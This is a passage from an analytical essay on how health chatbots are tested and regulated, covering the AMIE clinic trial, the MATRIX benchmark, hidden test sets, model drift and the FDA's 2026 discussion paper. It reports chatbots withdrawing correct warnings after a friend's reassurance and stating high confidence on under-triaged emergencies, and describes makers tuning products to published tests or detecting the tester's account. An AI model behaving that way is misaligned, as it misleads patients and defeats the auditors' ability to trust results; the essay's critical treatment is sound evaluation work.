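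Earlier benchmark results roughly predicted the direction of GPT-4o's effect on the officers' errors. The model could handle many clinical questions, and it helped officers make fewer mistakes. But a buyer who looked only at HealthBench's hard subset, on which GPT-4o scored zero, might have rejected a useful tool. OpenAI notes that its models' HealthBench performance doubled between GPT-4o and o3, but the Kenyan studies can't show whether o3 would have helped patients more. Penda valued quick answers over better reasoning, because officers find it hard to act on advice that arrives after they have explained the treatment.

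### AMIE in a Boston clinic

AMIE, Google's conversational system for taking medical histories and suggesting diagnoses, is much closer to the cataract chatbot. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AMIE with 100 adults who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the appointment. A doctor watched the whole conversation by screen sharing and could stop it if there was a risk of harm. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

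The supervising doctors stopped none of the conversations. By the rule of three, this result is still consistent with a true rate of stops of about 3 in 100. Supervisors did step in to speak to the patient three times, once to check for a possible emergency, which the patient did not have, once to clarify when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE about the date of an operation.

The study also left out the patients who would have been the hardest test of AMIE's safety. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health. Participants needed a computer, spoke English as their primary language and knew that a doctor was watching. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's ability to redirect an emergency in real care has not been studied.

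Within those limits, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 88 of the 98 cases with a completed appointment, and its first choice was right in 55. Doctors who rated the diagnoses and plans without knowing their source found AMIE's and the clinic's clinicians' similar overall, but judged the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

Simulations had only partly predicted this. Earlier versions of AMIE had outperformed primary care doctors when actors played the patients, but AMIE had no such advantage in the clinic. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the doctors in the simulations could only type, while those in Boston could examine patients, read their records and see what AMIE had written. Real patients also rated AMIE's conversations somewhat lower than actors had, and fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential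 or that it was honest and trustworthy. Patients who doubt a chatbot's confidentiality may well leave out embarrassing symptoms.

Brodeur and colleagues cite some trial evidence that having patients talk to a language model before seeing a specialist made consultations more efficient and improved patients' view of how well their care was coordinated. These results are useful, but they measure how well a clinic runs more than whether patients are injured.

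### Why tests and use diverge

Test scenarios usually supply facts that patients would not. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* required every message to contain all the clinical facts needed to decide how urgent the case was. The vignettes for ChatGPT Health gave exact durations, and half of them included findings such as test results. Simulated patients in benchmarks also rarely need help with something other than their stated reason for the visit. Two real patients in the AMIE study did, one with a concern related to pregnancy and one with a concern related to mental health. Both conversations had to end because the study excluded those topics.

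People also have little information to help them decide whether to trust an answer. In the psychiatric test, the chatbots under-triaged an emergency 23 times and rated their confidence as high each time, so a user who relied on stated confidence would have followed the bad advice.

The results also depend on the mix of cases. The chatbot answered 66% of Ramaswamy and colleagues' clear-cut vignettes correctly. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 60 could stay at home, 30 need an appointment within weeks, nine need one within two days and one has an emergency. With the same accuracy at each level of urgency, the chatbot would be right only about 56% of the time, mainly because it would send many people to a doctor who could stay at home. Missed emergencies would fall to about one in every 200 users.

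Even that calculation assumes that real users' emergencies resemble those in the test. Someone who recognises a stroke will probably call an ambulance without asking a chatbot, while someone with a slowly worsening asthma attack may well ask one. If so, the emergencies people ask chatbots about are disproportionately the unclear ones, on which ChatGPT Health did worst.

A chatbot's safety in use depends partly on whether staff read its output in time and catch its mistakes. In Boston, clinicians reported in 16 of the 60 completed surveys that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's summary before the appointment. In Nairobi, some officers wrote up their notes after the patient had already gone to collect the medicine, so the tool's warning came too late. If the cataract chatbot correctly flagged our patient's flashes, the alert could also go unread. A nurse who read every transcript could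 catch enough errors to make a mediocre chatbot fairly safe.

Finally, chatbots can change their advice over a long conversation, as they did when they withdrew correct warnings in Mittal and colleagues' study. Single-message tests can show only the beginning of this. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added a remark such as a friend's view that the problem was nothing serious, ChatGPT Health changed its advice in 13% of borderline responses, compared with 3% without one. Only slightly more than half of the changes were towards less urgent care. If a patient's worries and a friend's reassurances alternate over 20 messages, their effect on the final advice is much harder to predict.

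Missing facts and drift make a chatbot more dangerous in use than in testing, while follow-up questions and watchful staff make it safer. A maker therefore can't assume that a pass rate is either the best or the worst case for safety in use.

### Compared with what patients would get otherwise

Defenders of health chatbots reply that human care fails too, and that a chatbot should have to be better than the care people would otherwise receive, not perfect. Korom and colleagues' Kenyan results give this argument some support. They imply that, without the tool, reviewers found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in about 57%. These percentages are rough, because two doctors reading the same notes often disagreed about whether there was an error. Still, a tool that makes occasional mistakes could clearly improve on this care.

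The same standard can count against a chatbot. In Bean and colleagues' study, the alternative was mostly an ordinary search at home, and participants who used the models did no better. This is a more serious criticism than wrong answers alone, because the participants gained nothing from models with far more knowledge than they had.

Ramaswamy and colleagues had no human comparison group. They write that no experienced clinician would have delayed the cases that ChatGPT Health under-triaged, but a person at home with a tight chest may be choosing between the chatbot and a search engine, a telephone advice line, a relative or waiting until morning. According to OpenAI figures quoted in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), more than 40 million people consult ChatGPT about health every day. Some of them would otherwise have called a doctor and others would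 have done nothing, so the same answer could delay care for one person and speed it up for another.

For a clinic's own chatbot, the comparison is easier to define. If nurses used to ring every cataract patient, the chatbot has to do about as well as the nurses did, including on busy days when they hurried. If patients previously heard nothing until their next appointment, a chatbot that catches half of retinal detachments could be a large improvement, provided it doesn't falsely reassure people who would otherwise have rung the clinic. The chatbot's effect on patients therefore depends on the care it replaces, which a benchmark score doesn't reflect.

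To measure that effect without waiting for patients to go blind, the clinic could switch sites to the chatbot at randomly chosen times and record how many hours pass between a patient's first flashes and an eye examination. Every patient with flashes would provide data, whereas only a handful a year would lose their sight. The Kenyan trial suggests that better care on paper doesn't always lead to better health, but the link between delay and lost sight is unusually direct for a detaching retina.

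## What makes a test result usable by an auditor

Premise 6 is that an outsider can rely on a benchmark result as evidence about the chatbot patients are using. Suppose the maker of the cataract chatbot tells a hospital that the chatbot passed 95% of its safety tests. The hospital's auditor can learn little from that number without knowing which version the maker tested, who graded the conversations, what counted as a pass, and how many earlier attempts scored lower.

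### What to ask for besides the score

The maker should set the scoring rules and the pass mark before testing, and disclose every attempt. Suppose the pass mark is 95 safe conversations out of 100, and the chatbot handles only 90% of conversations safely. It has about a 6% chance of passing on any one attempt, but if the maker runs the test ten times on fresh conversations and reports only the best result, the chance rises to about 45%.

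The test report also has to identify the deployed configuration in full, including the documents the chatbot can look up and settings such as temperature. The FDA would likewise evaluate "the final user-facing device", according to its discussion paper as quoted by Innolitics. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (WSGR), results for a foundation model alone are unlikely to establish the competency of a device built on it.

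The auditor needs the full logs, including the conversations that passed, because any hazard the judge missed will be among those that passed. A clinician can re-mark a random sample of the passed conversations. The failures also need to be sorted by hazard, so that the auditor can tell five needless ambulance calls from five patients falsely reassured about a detaching retina.

Someone other than the maker should be able to repeat the test. A language model's wording can vary between runs, but the same version on the same scenarios should fail about as often. If the true pass rate is 95%, two runs of 400 conversations could differ by three percentage points by chance. A gap of ten points between the maker's result and the repeat would suggest that the maker tested a different version or used different scenarios.

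Finally, the people who mark the conversations should know the subject and have no stake in the result. According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper calls for adjudicators who are independent of both the company seeking authorisation and the developer of the foundation model, even when the adjudicators are language models. Read literally, this would rule out using Gemini to judge a chatbot built on Gemini.

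### MATRIX as audit evidence

| What an auditor needs | How MATRIX does |
|---|---|
| Criteria fixed in advance | It has a published list of expected behaviours and failures, but no pass mark |
| An identified deployed configuration | It compared five foundation models, all with the same prompt, and no product that patients use |
| Full logs | Lim and colleagues release their tools, prompts, scenarios and datasets; an auditor should still ask whether they discarded any runs |
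| Reproducible runs | Anyone can repeat the method, but the original results only for as long as suppliers keep the tested models available |
| A qualified tester without a stake | Clinicians helped to check the judge, but most of the authors list a chatbot company as their affiliation, and the judge was also a contestant |
| Failures as well as averages | The paper gives pass rates for each of its 14 hazard scenarios and each clinical use; an auditor would also want the failed conversations, to see what went wrong in each |

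Lim and colleagues' paper lists 12 authors, eight of them affiliated with Ufonia. The company's product was not in the comparison, so the ranking gave it no direct advantage. Ufonia still has an interest in the test, because if regulators adopted MATRIX, it would already understand the hazards and the scoring, and its rivals would have to catch up. Releasing the materials reduces that advantage and lets critics look for scenarios that suit Ufonia's way of building a chatbot.

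The published scores therefore fail premise 6 for any product on the market. The method could come much closer to meeting it if a hospital or university used the released tools to test the chatbot its patients will use, after setting a pass mark for each hazard and choosing an independent judge. But the chatbot's maker can download the same tools and use them to prepare the chatbot for the test.

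### Published tests leak, and hidden tests are hard to check

Anyone can inspect a published test, find its mistakes and repeat it. But the test may end up in a model's training data (contamination), and developers can also deliberately tune a product to it. Garcia and colleagues point out that outsiders find leaks hard to detect because they can't trace what a model was trained on. They cite Xia and others, who made subtle changes to a well-known set of programming problems and found that the scores of 51 models fell by an average of 39.4%. This suggests that many of the models had learned the particular problems better than the skill.

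The evidence that medical benchmark questions have leaked into training data is less direct. Tobey and colleagues describe a September 2025 study in which Microsoft Research stress-tested six leading models on medical benchmarks that include images. The models often answered correctly even after the researchers removed the images, and they changed their answers after trivial changes to the prompt. A model that gives the right diagnosis without the X-ray may have seen the question in training or guessed from clues in the wording. The study is therefore good evidence that the scores overstate medical skill, but it can't establish that the questions had leaked.

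MATRIX is less exposed to memorisation than an exam, because a simulated patient produces each conversation afresh and there is no answer key to learn. Tuning is the greater danger. A developer could copy the 28 expected behaviours into its chatbot's prompt, which would be good if the chatbot then gave real patients the right advice. But the chatbot might react only to the words the simulated patient tends to use, catching "flashing lights" but missing a patient who talked about sparks.

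Makers of heart monitors have had this problem for much longer. The standards for testing software that detects dangerous heart rhythms rely on three databases of recordings from the mid-1970s, according to the FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification*. The recordings have been public for decades, so a company may well have used them to develop the software that is later tested on them.

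The University of California San Francisco (UCSF) built a sequestered test set, meaning that the companies being tested never see its recordings or labels. It contains 19 months of recordings from 5,319 intensive-care patients. According to UCSF's *LAD FAQ*, a company pays for a report and sends the university its program. University staff run the program on every recording, compare its alarms with the experts' labels, send back the results and delete the program. The company also gets sample data that shows the format.

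Outsiders can't check the labels of a hidden test either, so they depend on what its owner discloses. The FDA's summary discloses a fair amount. Three nurses independently reviewed each suspected episode of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, and disagreements went to a fourth nurse and then to an expert team. The university's staff also searched a random sample of the recordings for missed episodes, and estimated that the database contains fewer than 400 of them, compared with 6,568 labelled ones.

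The summary also shows the test's weaknesses. The database has only 32 episodes of ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood. By the earlier calculation for clean test runs, a program that caught all 32 could still miss about 9% of such episodes. Full reports give results for each recording, so a company that submitted its program repeatedly could learn which changes raised its score without seeing the data.

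A hosted chatbot is harder to test in secret than the company programs UCSF runs on its own system, because the chatbot has to receive every message the simulated patient sends. The maker's servers, and usually those of the foundation model's supplier, then hold a copy of the test. The tester could use contracts to stop both companies from keeping the conversations, or write new conversations for each round. It could also install the whole product in a closed environment, though suppliers of hosted models may refuse. The tester should sign in as an ordinary patient, because a maker that recognised the tester's account could give that account a better configuration.

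The best compromise is probably to publish the hazards, the scoring rules and the judge's error rates, and to hide only the test conversations currently in use. The tester could publish those conversations once it had replaced them. In the meantime, an auditor bound by confidentiality could inspect them.

### When the model changes under an authorised product

A test result applies to one version of a chatbot, and many chatbots depend on a foundation model that another company controls. If that company updates the model for unrelated reasons, a cataract surgery chatbot could start answering differently even though its maker changed nothing.

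Device rules don't handle performance drift well. Lenz notes that the FDA's quality-system regulation ties new verification after release to design changes. A generative product's performance can drift without the manufacturer changing the design. The FDA is considering how much control different changes need. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range from recording the change within the company's own quality system to obtaining FDA authorisation before making it.

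**Predetermined change control plans** let a company get changes authorised before it makes them. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they could have. The FDA reviews the plan along with the product. The company can then make those changes without a new submission each time, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The first plans date from 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to Covington.

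The plan for the cataract chatbot might allow a newer version of the same foundation model if the updated chatbot handles 300 new emergency conversations without a failure. No FDA reviewer has to look at the result before patients get the new version, so the quality of the benchmark matters more than it did in the original submission, where reviewers had other evidence. The plan does not help with a change that the company neither planned nor noticed.

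Version pinning means arranging with the supplier to keep using one fixed version of the model. Innolitics advises companies to negotiate this now, along with notice of any changes. Pinning keeps the test result relevant only until the supplier retires that version, after which the chatbot's maker has to switch on the supplier's timetable. An auditor also has to trust that the version name still refers to the same model. If the maker runs the model on its own computers, the auditor can compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one in the test report. If the model is hosted, the auditor needs the supplier's cooperation, which a confidential master file at the FDA might one day make easier.

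Re-testing can catch changes that nobody announced. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a test every night would be enough to detect a supplier's unexpected update. That depends on the size of the change. Suppose the maker of the cataract chatbot runs 400 conversations a night, and an update raises the failure rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100. The expected number of failures rises from two a night to four. If the maker investigates whenever it sees six or more, it will have about six false alarms a year and will catch the change on only about one night in five.

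Pooling the results over a week works much better. An alarm set at 23 failures in 2,800 conversations would give the maker about an 85% chance of catching the change in the first full week, with about one false alarm a year. But patients would have been using the worse version all that week. Nightly runs would also make a hidden test less reliable over time, so the maker should monitor with an open set of conversations and save the hidden one for formal re-tests.

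The automated judge can change too. Garcia and colleagues warn that a model used as an evaluator needs repeated checks for drift. If the pass rate drops overnight, the first step should be to have the judge grade old transcripts whose correct verdicts are known.

### How an outside test gains official standing

The FDA has several ways of accepting a test or a laboratory once and relying on it for many products, but none yet covers chatbot conversations. If a regulator instead examined each company's benchmark from scratch, the work would be slow and the results would be hard to compare.

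The closest fit is the Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT) programme, through which the FDA qualified the UCSF database in March 2024. The agency will rely on a qualified tool's results within a stated context of use. The UCSF database's context is detecting three deadly heart rhythms in adults in three types of intensive-care unit. The developer first proposes the context and a plan for gathering evidence, and if the FDA accepts these, the developer submits the evidence. Once a tool is qualified, companies can use it in that context without proving again that it is suitable, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)*. The agency charges no fee and publishes a summary of the evidence for each tool it qualifies.

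The programme is small. The FDA qualified its first tool in October 2017 and had listed 21 by February 2026, including patient questionnaires and computer models of how implants heat up in MRI scanners. A good result from a qualified tool also doesn't guarantee authorisation. In its summary for the UCSF database, the FDA warns that a report may not be sufficient evidence for a submission, and that machine learning, for example, may need more data.

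A realistic context of use for MATRIX would be narrow, such as measuring how often an English-language chatbot commits the listed failures in routine follow-up after cataract surgery. Lim and colleagues would need much stronger evidence that the simulated patients provoke the same failures as real ones. They would also have to specify which model plays the patient and which one judges, since replacing either could change the results.

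The Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA) approves laboratories rather than tests. An FDA-recognised accreditation body assesses each laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and the FDA then decides whether to admit it. When a company submits a summary report from an admitted laboratory, the FDA generally doesn't ask for more detail about the methods. According to the FDA's *Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA)*, the scheme covers only biocompatibility (whether a material harms the body) and the basic safety and essential performance of electrical medical equipment.

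Accreditation establishes that a laboratory is competent, not that it is independent. The FDA's *Testing Laboratories* explains that manufacturers' in-house laboratories can join the scheme, and that outside laboratories should work with the manufacturer on the test plan. The FDA audits the laboratories by reading the accreditation body's latest report or by inspecting them itself. In September 2025 it announced that it had expelled several after such audits, in some cases because of concerns about the integrity of their data. A similar scheme for chatbots would need inspectors who can tell whether a laboratory ran the conversations it reported.

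Recognised consensus standards are the third route. The FDA keeps a list of these standards, and a company can meet certain requirements by declaring that its product conforms to one of them. TechNation reported that the first AI document on the list was guidance from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. In February 2026 the agency added an AAMI report on the cybersecurity of devices that use machine learning, according to Arnett's *FDA Recognizes AAMI CR515*. Both documents are about managing risks, and neither sets a pass mark for a conversation with a patient. A standard for chatbots would have to define the hazards, the method and the acceptable failure rates, and experts don't yet agree on these.

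### Private assurance and the dispute over who runs it

Without waiting for the government, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US nonprofit founded by clinicians, tried to build a network of "assurance labs" where developers could have their products checked. Its draft rules for certifying the labs were based on ISO/IEC 17025. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI floats draft framework to certify AI assurance labs* reports that CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, expected members to want common measures so that developers couldn't pick the lab likely to give them the best result.

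CHAI later called the labs "assurance resource providers", and it had certified two of them by autumn 2025. According to CHAI's *Assurance Resource Providers*, the developer approved the parameters of the performance report and publishing the results was optional, so a developer could keep an unfavorable result private. UCSF also charges the companies whose programs it tests, but its report includes the same measurements for every company.

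The Trump administration objected to CHAI's role more than to its methods. In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, wrote in a Washington Examiner opinion piece (*Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*) that the health department would not let CHAI or any other private body act as an "implicitly government-backed regulator". They also refused to make taxpayers fund assurance labs. O'Neill called CHAI a potential "cartel" that could pressure startups into joining, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*). CHAI's backers included Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, but Anderson replied that its 3,000 members included startups and smaller health-care providers.

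CHAI has since dropped the labs, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Politics was part of the difficulty, but developers also worried about their intellectual property, particularly if the labs were in academic medical centres, which may develop AI products of their own.

The critics reasonably objected to large companies helping to write the tests that their smaller competitors must pass, but without outside testers, the maker usually ends up testing its own product. The FDA seems to recognise this problem. Less than a year after the opinion piece, it asked in a discussion paper whether qualified third parties could hold sequestered datasets and carry out parts of the testing, with MDDT and ASCA as possible models. The government would then set the rules and check the testers, which would avoid much of the objection to CHAI.

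The Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, partnered with CHAI in June 2025 and a year later launched a voluntary certificate called Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare. Hospitals earn it for how they govern, monitor and evaluate the AI they use. The programme does not certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, announced in July that it was the first health system to receive the certificate.

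If a certified hospital used the cataract chatbot, an auditor could expect to find someone responsible for it and a record of problems. The certificate would not be evidence that the chatbot recognises a detaching retina. The hospital would have to get that evidence from the maker or test the chatbot itself, which a small clinic may not have the staff to do. Tobey and colleagues describe a pilot network in which the Health AI Partnership, led by Duke University's health innovation institute, supports organisations that can't evaluate AI tools alone. Two lawyers at their firm, including Tobey, sit on the partnership's leadership council. Shared testing like this could give small clinics an evaluator that works for the buyer instead of the seller.

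## How the FDA and the UK propose to use benchmarks

In its 30-page discussion paper of 18 August 2026, the FDA asks 26 questions and gives benchmarks a central place, but it has not decided to use them. It also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what it describes. Lenz thinks that the FDA's ideas for testing before sale fit existing processes, but that its ideas for control after sale may need new authority.

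### The two risk axes

The FDA would judge the risk of each function of a product by how independently the function acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The least independent functions give information, such as a heart disease risk score, without directing anyone to act. More independent functions direct someone to act, for example by telling a patient to go to an emergency department. The most independent functions take action themselves, either under a clinician's supervision or alone.

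Innolitics reports that the FDA places suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid, as one example. Advising someone whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to adjust long-acting insulin, ranks high even though the software only gives advice. In the FDA's examples of software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection would carry less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

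If the cataract chatbot only passed answers to a nurse, it would be near the low end of the first scale. If it told our patient to ring the urgent eye line, it would be directing her to act, and a wrong answer could leave her blind in one eye. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the advice less directive in the FDA's view.

The risk could be higher when the user is a patient rather than a clinician, or a generalist rather than a specialist, because they may be less able to recognise a bad answer. It could also rise during a conversation, which can begin with general information and become more directive, according to Arnold & Porter, so a maker can't judge the risk from the first few messages. The FDA counts both under-escalation and over-escalation as safety problems.

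Lenz compares the two scales with ISO 14971's probability and severity of harm. The comparison works for severity, but independence is only a rough substitute for probability. Independence reflects how likely someone is to catch a mistake before it hurts a patient, not how often the chatbot makes one.

Covington points out that the FDA doesn't explain how much evidence it would expect at each position on the grid, or how the grid relates to the three legal classes of device. The FDA also doesn't settle which functions count as devices. The maker of the cataract chatbot could therefore work out that its product is fairly risky but still not know how many test conversations or patients it needs.

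### Ten things to benchmark

The FDA lists ten elements that a benchmark could test, and the maker would choose among them according to the product's intended use and risk. The last column gives illustrative examples for the cataract chatbot.

| Element | What the FDA would test | Possible test conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | Time to escalation, false reassurance, and escalation errors in both directions | A patient mentions floaters, then says they are probably nothing |
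| Staying within its purpose | Resistance to manipulation and gradual drift; needless refusals also count as failures | A patient asks about her husband's chest pain |
| Recognising uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information | A patient asks when she can swim, and surgeons' advice varies |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients | A patient asks whether to stop her eye drops |
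| Gathering information | Follow-up questions and hasty conclusions | A patient says only that her eye "feels funny" |
| Handling numbers | Doses, unit conversions and implausible values | A patient reports using her drops 40 times a day |
| Communication | Clear language, empathy, and pressure on the user | A patient doesn't understand the word "retina" |
| Reliability | Repeated runs, different wordings and long conversations | A patient says "sparks" instead of "flashes" |
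| Performance across groups | Dialects, accents, literacy and demographic groups | Patients with different accents report the same emergency |
| Acting safely, for agentic products only | Planning, noticing errors in other software, and human checks before irreversible steps | The booking system rejects an urgent appointment |

MATRIX covers the first and fifth elements best, because it includes emergencies and symptoms that call for follow-up questions. Its published run left out the input types in which patients ask clinical questions, an obvious way to test the fourth element. A maker that submitted a MATRIX score would need other tests to fill these gaps.

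Makers would have to run these tests on the finished product, not on the foundation model alone. They would also have to set their methods and acceptance criteria in advance, and base their scoring rules on clinical guidelines or have experts validate them. The agency also recognises that public benchmarks can leak into training data, become too easy to distinguish good products from better ones, or fail to represent real patients.

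Innolitics hopes for a shared benchmark, which would let reviewers compare scores across submissions. But a shared benchmark can't cover both eye surgery and insulin in depth. The FDA would also consider a maker's own tests, which could match the intended use much more closely, though the maker could also write easy ones. The most practical arrangement would be a shared set of general safety scenarios plus a product-specific set that an independent party has reviewed.

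### Automated judges and virtual patients

The FDA's paper leaves room for automated judges if they meet the same independence rule as human ones. Innolitics adds that a judge must be qualified in the clinical subject and that the maker must check it against a sample marked by people. Both are sensible, but the second may be Innolitics' own reading of the paper. The firm sells this kind of testing, so it benefits if the FDA accepts automated judges.

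A judge model from an unrelated company could still wrongly fail one safe conversation in six, as MATRIX's judge did in validation. At an earlier meeting of the FDA's digital-health advisory committee, FDA scientist Badano compared three methods of evaluation, according to an agency summary. Standard datasets allow large comparisons, but developers may tune products to them. Experts adapt better to the clinical case but are expensive and subjective. Automated evaluation needs careful oversight. The FDA could combine expert and automated evaluation by having clinicians mark a random sample of each product's conversations and using their verdicts to correct the automated score.

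The agency also invites makers to use "virtual patient avatars", which include simulated patients. According to Wilson Sonsini, the agency asks how makers should measure and allow for the differences between synthetic and real data. The research on simulated users described earlier does not provide a simple way to correct for these differences.

The FDA would let makers add synthetic cases to tests on past patients' data where real cases are scarce. Real cases are scarcest for rare emergencies, where a mistake does the most harm. A maker could have hundreds of real conversations about sore eyes but rely almost entirely on synthetic ones for detached retinas. Reporting real and synthetic cases separately would let a reviewer see this.

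### Five forms of clinical confirmation

The FDA would follow benchmarking with clinical confirmation, which can take five forms. Innolitics lists them in order of increasing rigour and patient contact, and the FDA would not require the last one for every product.

**Retrospective evaluation** uses real information from past patients. This is straightforward for software that reads scans, because the scan stays the same whichever program reads it. Recordings of old cataract calls are less useful for testing a chatbot, because the patient was answering the nurse's questions. If the chatbot asks something else, the recording contains no answer. The maker can use the recordings to test single replies or the final summary, but not a whole conversation.

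**Shadow deployment** means running the product in a working clinic while hiding its output from everyone involved in care. The cataract chatbot could listen to a nurse's calls and draft what it would have said. This would expose it to real accents, interruptions and rare complaints without endangering anyone. But the patient would be answering the nurse, not the chatbot, so the test would miss problems that build up over a conversation, such as the chatbot withdrawing a correct warning.

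**Standardised patient interactions** use trained actors, as medical schools do in practical exams. This is the first form in which the chatbot must hold a complete conversation with a person. It could also be a fairly cheap way to test rare emergencies. If each conversation took ten minutes, actors could act out 300 emergencies in 50 hours. However, the maker would need many different scripts, and the actors, unlike real patients, would not be afraid for their own sight.

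In **clinician adjudication**, clinicians judge how the product handled real cases, with or without knowing the source of each answer. This can reveal bad advice that an automated judge missed. The clinicians need enough information about each case, since a transcript alone won't show, for example, whether a patient's retina was detaching.

**Prospective studies** follow patients who use the product, sometimes with a randomly chosen comparison group. AMIE's trial in Boston and the second trial of AI Consult in Nairobi were prospective. Only a prospective study can show what patients do after receiving the advice, but even a large one can miss rare injuries.

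Innolitics advises makers to choose the lightest form that their product's risk allows. For a chatbot that talks to patients, the two lightest forms leave out most of the interaction. A reasonable minimum for the cataract chatbot would be to test emergencies with actors and routine calls in a supervised study.

Makers also need to know what to compare the results with. The FDA suggests a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or the performance of a typical clinician. The panel is probably the harder standard, because several experts with time to confer should make fewer mistakes than one busy clinician. The agency also asks whether makers should sometimes compare the product with the care patients would get without it, including no care at all. That standard would vary from clinic to clinic.

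The FDA would sometimes assess the clinician and the product together. This approach would suit a cataract chatbot whose transcripts a nurse reads, provided the study reproduced the nurse's normal workload. The agency has not decided how large these studies should be and asks for advice.

### Should regulators treat chatbots like doctors?

The FDA calls its approach "competency-based" and models it loosely on how doctors qualify. It cites two 2026 licensing proposals, one by Patel and Blumenthal and the other by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, and a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper by Freyer and others. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the agency notes that two recent papers found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device rules to evaluate effectively.

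The argument for comparing chatbots to new doctors is that neither can be tested on every situation they might face. States use exams to test a sample of a doctor's knowledge, then require supervised practice. A regulator could similarly test a sample of a chatbot's abilities, then monitor it in use.

The analogy with doctors is weak on exams because a chatbot's results are less reliable evidence of how it will perform in practice. Someone who has studied medicine and can diagnose a detached retina on paper will usually react when a patient mentions flashing lights, but language models have done well on medical exams and then struggled with practical clinical tasks. A faulty model can also repeat the same mistake in every clinic that uses it, whereas a bad doctor harms only his or her own patients. However, a tester can put a chatbot through thousands of emergencies, which isn't possible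 with a doctor. Supervised practice therefore seems the more useful half of the analogy, and a chatbot's exam should be far longer than a doctor's.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and foundation-model companies, objects to the word "competency" because it might suggest human-like ability. It wants the FDA to assess specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and to report where a product is unreliable. This is a good objection, especially because patients might trust a "competent" chatbot with questions it was never tested on. The FDA could address it within its ten elements by publishing results for each task.

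Some doctors object to licensing AI. A resolution submitted to the American Medical Association (2026) in March, before the FDA's paper appeared, would have the association draft laws against substituting AI for a physician in prescribing or managing care, and try to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The FDA has not proposed such licences. It borrows the way doctors are assessed but would still authorise one product for one stated use.

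Lenz makes the more practical objection that benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially describe verification and validation, which device makers already carry out. Verification checks that a product meets its written requirements, and validation checks that it meets users' needs. New names could confuse companies that have to record the same test under both systems, particularly when generative AI is only one part of a device.

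The objection is largely right. As Lenz notes, most of the FDA's methods have precedents with other devices. These precedents strengthen the case for admitting benchmark results, because existing rules already allow for them. They also mean that a maker must still say which requirements a test is supposed to verify.

### Less proof before sale, more checking afterwards

The FDA asks whether it should accept greater uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors the product more closely afterwards. It suggests three methods:

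- The maker could repeat the benchmark on a schedule, and whenever the model or other components change.
- Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations.
- The maker could watch for declining performance as patients, data or the underlying model change.

The agency also asks whether software could carry out some of this monitoring, and how anyone would evaluate that software.

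Innolitics has lobbied for this exchange since 2024 and considers it the paper's most important idea. Monitoring has the advantage of continuing as the product changes, whereas a study before sale covers one version of the product and one group of patients, and is often done months before launch. But monitoring finds failures only after patients have encountered them, and can take a long time to find rare ones.

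Suppose 50 clinics like the invented one start using the cataract chatbot after it has handled 30 emergency conversations without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be nearly 10%. Across a year's 500,000 calls, one per patient, about 1,000 patients would report signs of a detaching retina. At that rate, the chatbot would mishandle about 100 of them. If every failure were false reassurance, about 30 patients would lose sight in one eye. If clinicians reviewed a random 1% of the calls, they would read 5,000 transcripts to find about ten emergencies, of which the chatbot would have mishandled about one.

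Reviewing every conversation that mentions a change in vision would work much better than reviewing a random sample. A search for "flashes" or "floaters" would still miss patients who describe them in other words, so the clinics would also need to check what patients with confirmed detachments had told the chatbot. Every transcript must record the exact version that produced it, so that the clinics can tell weeks later whether an injury came from a version still in use.

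Staged authorisation would limit the damage. A regulator could first allow the chatbot in two clinics, where a nurse reads every transcript the same day, then extend its use if the results were good. At five minutes per transcript, this would take about 1,700 hours a year, roughly one nurse's full-time work. The two clinics would see about 40 emergencies in a year. If the chatbot handled all of them correctly, its true failure rate could still be about 7%. The first stage would protect patients well but provide little evidence about rare emergencies, so the maker would still need strong tests before sale.

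The FDA has considered similar exchanges before. Its 2019 guidance describes when greater uncertainty before sale might be appropriate if controls after sale balance it. Lenz cites another guidance document, under which the FDA may authorise a device while questions about its effectiveness remain, if data are collected after sale. In her experience, the FDA's device centre has been reluctant to make this exchange. The 2026 proposal could go further, because it covers uncertainty about benefit and risk, which includes uncertainty about safety.

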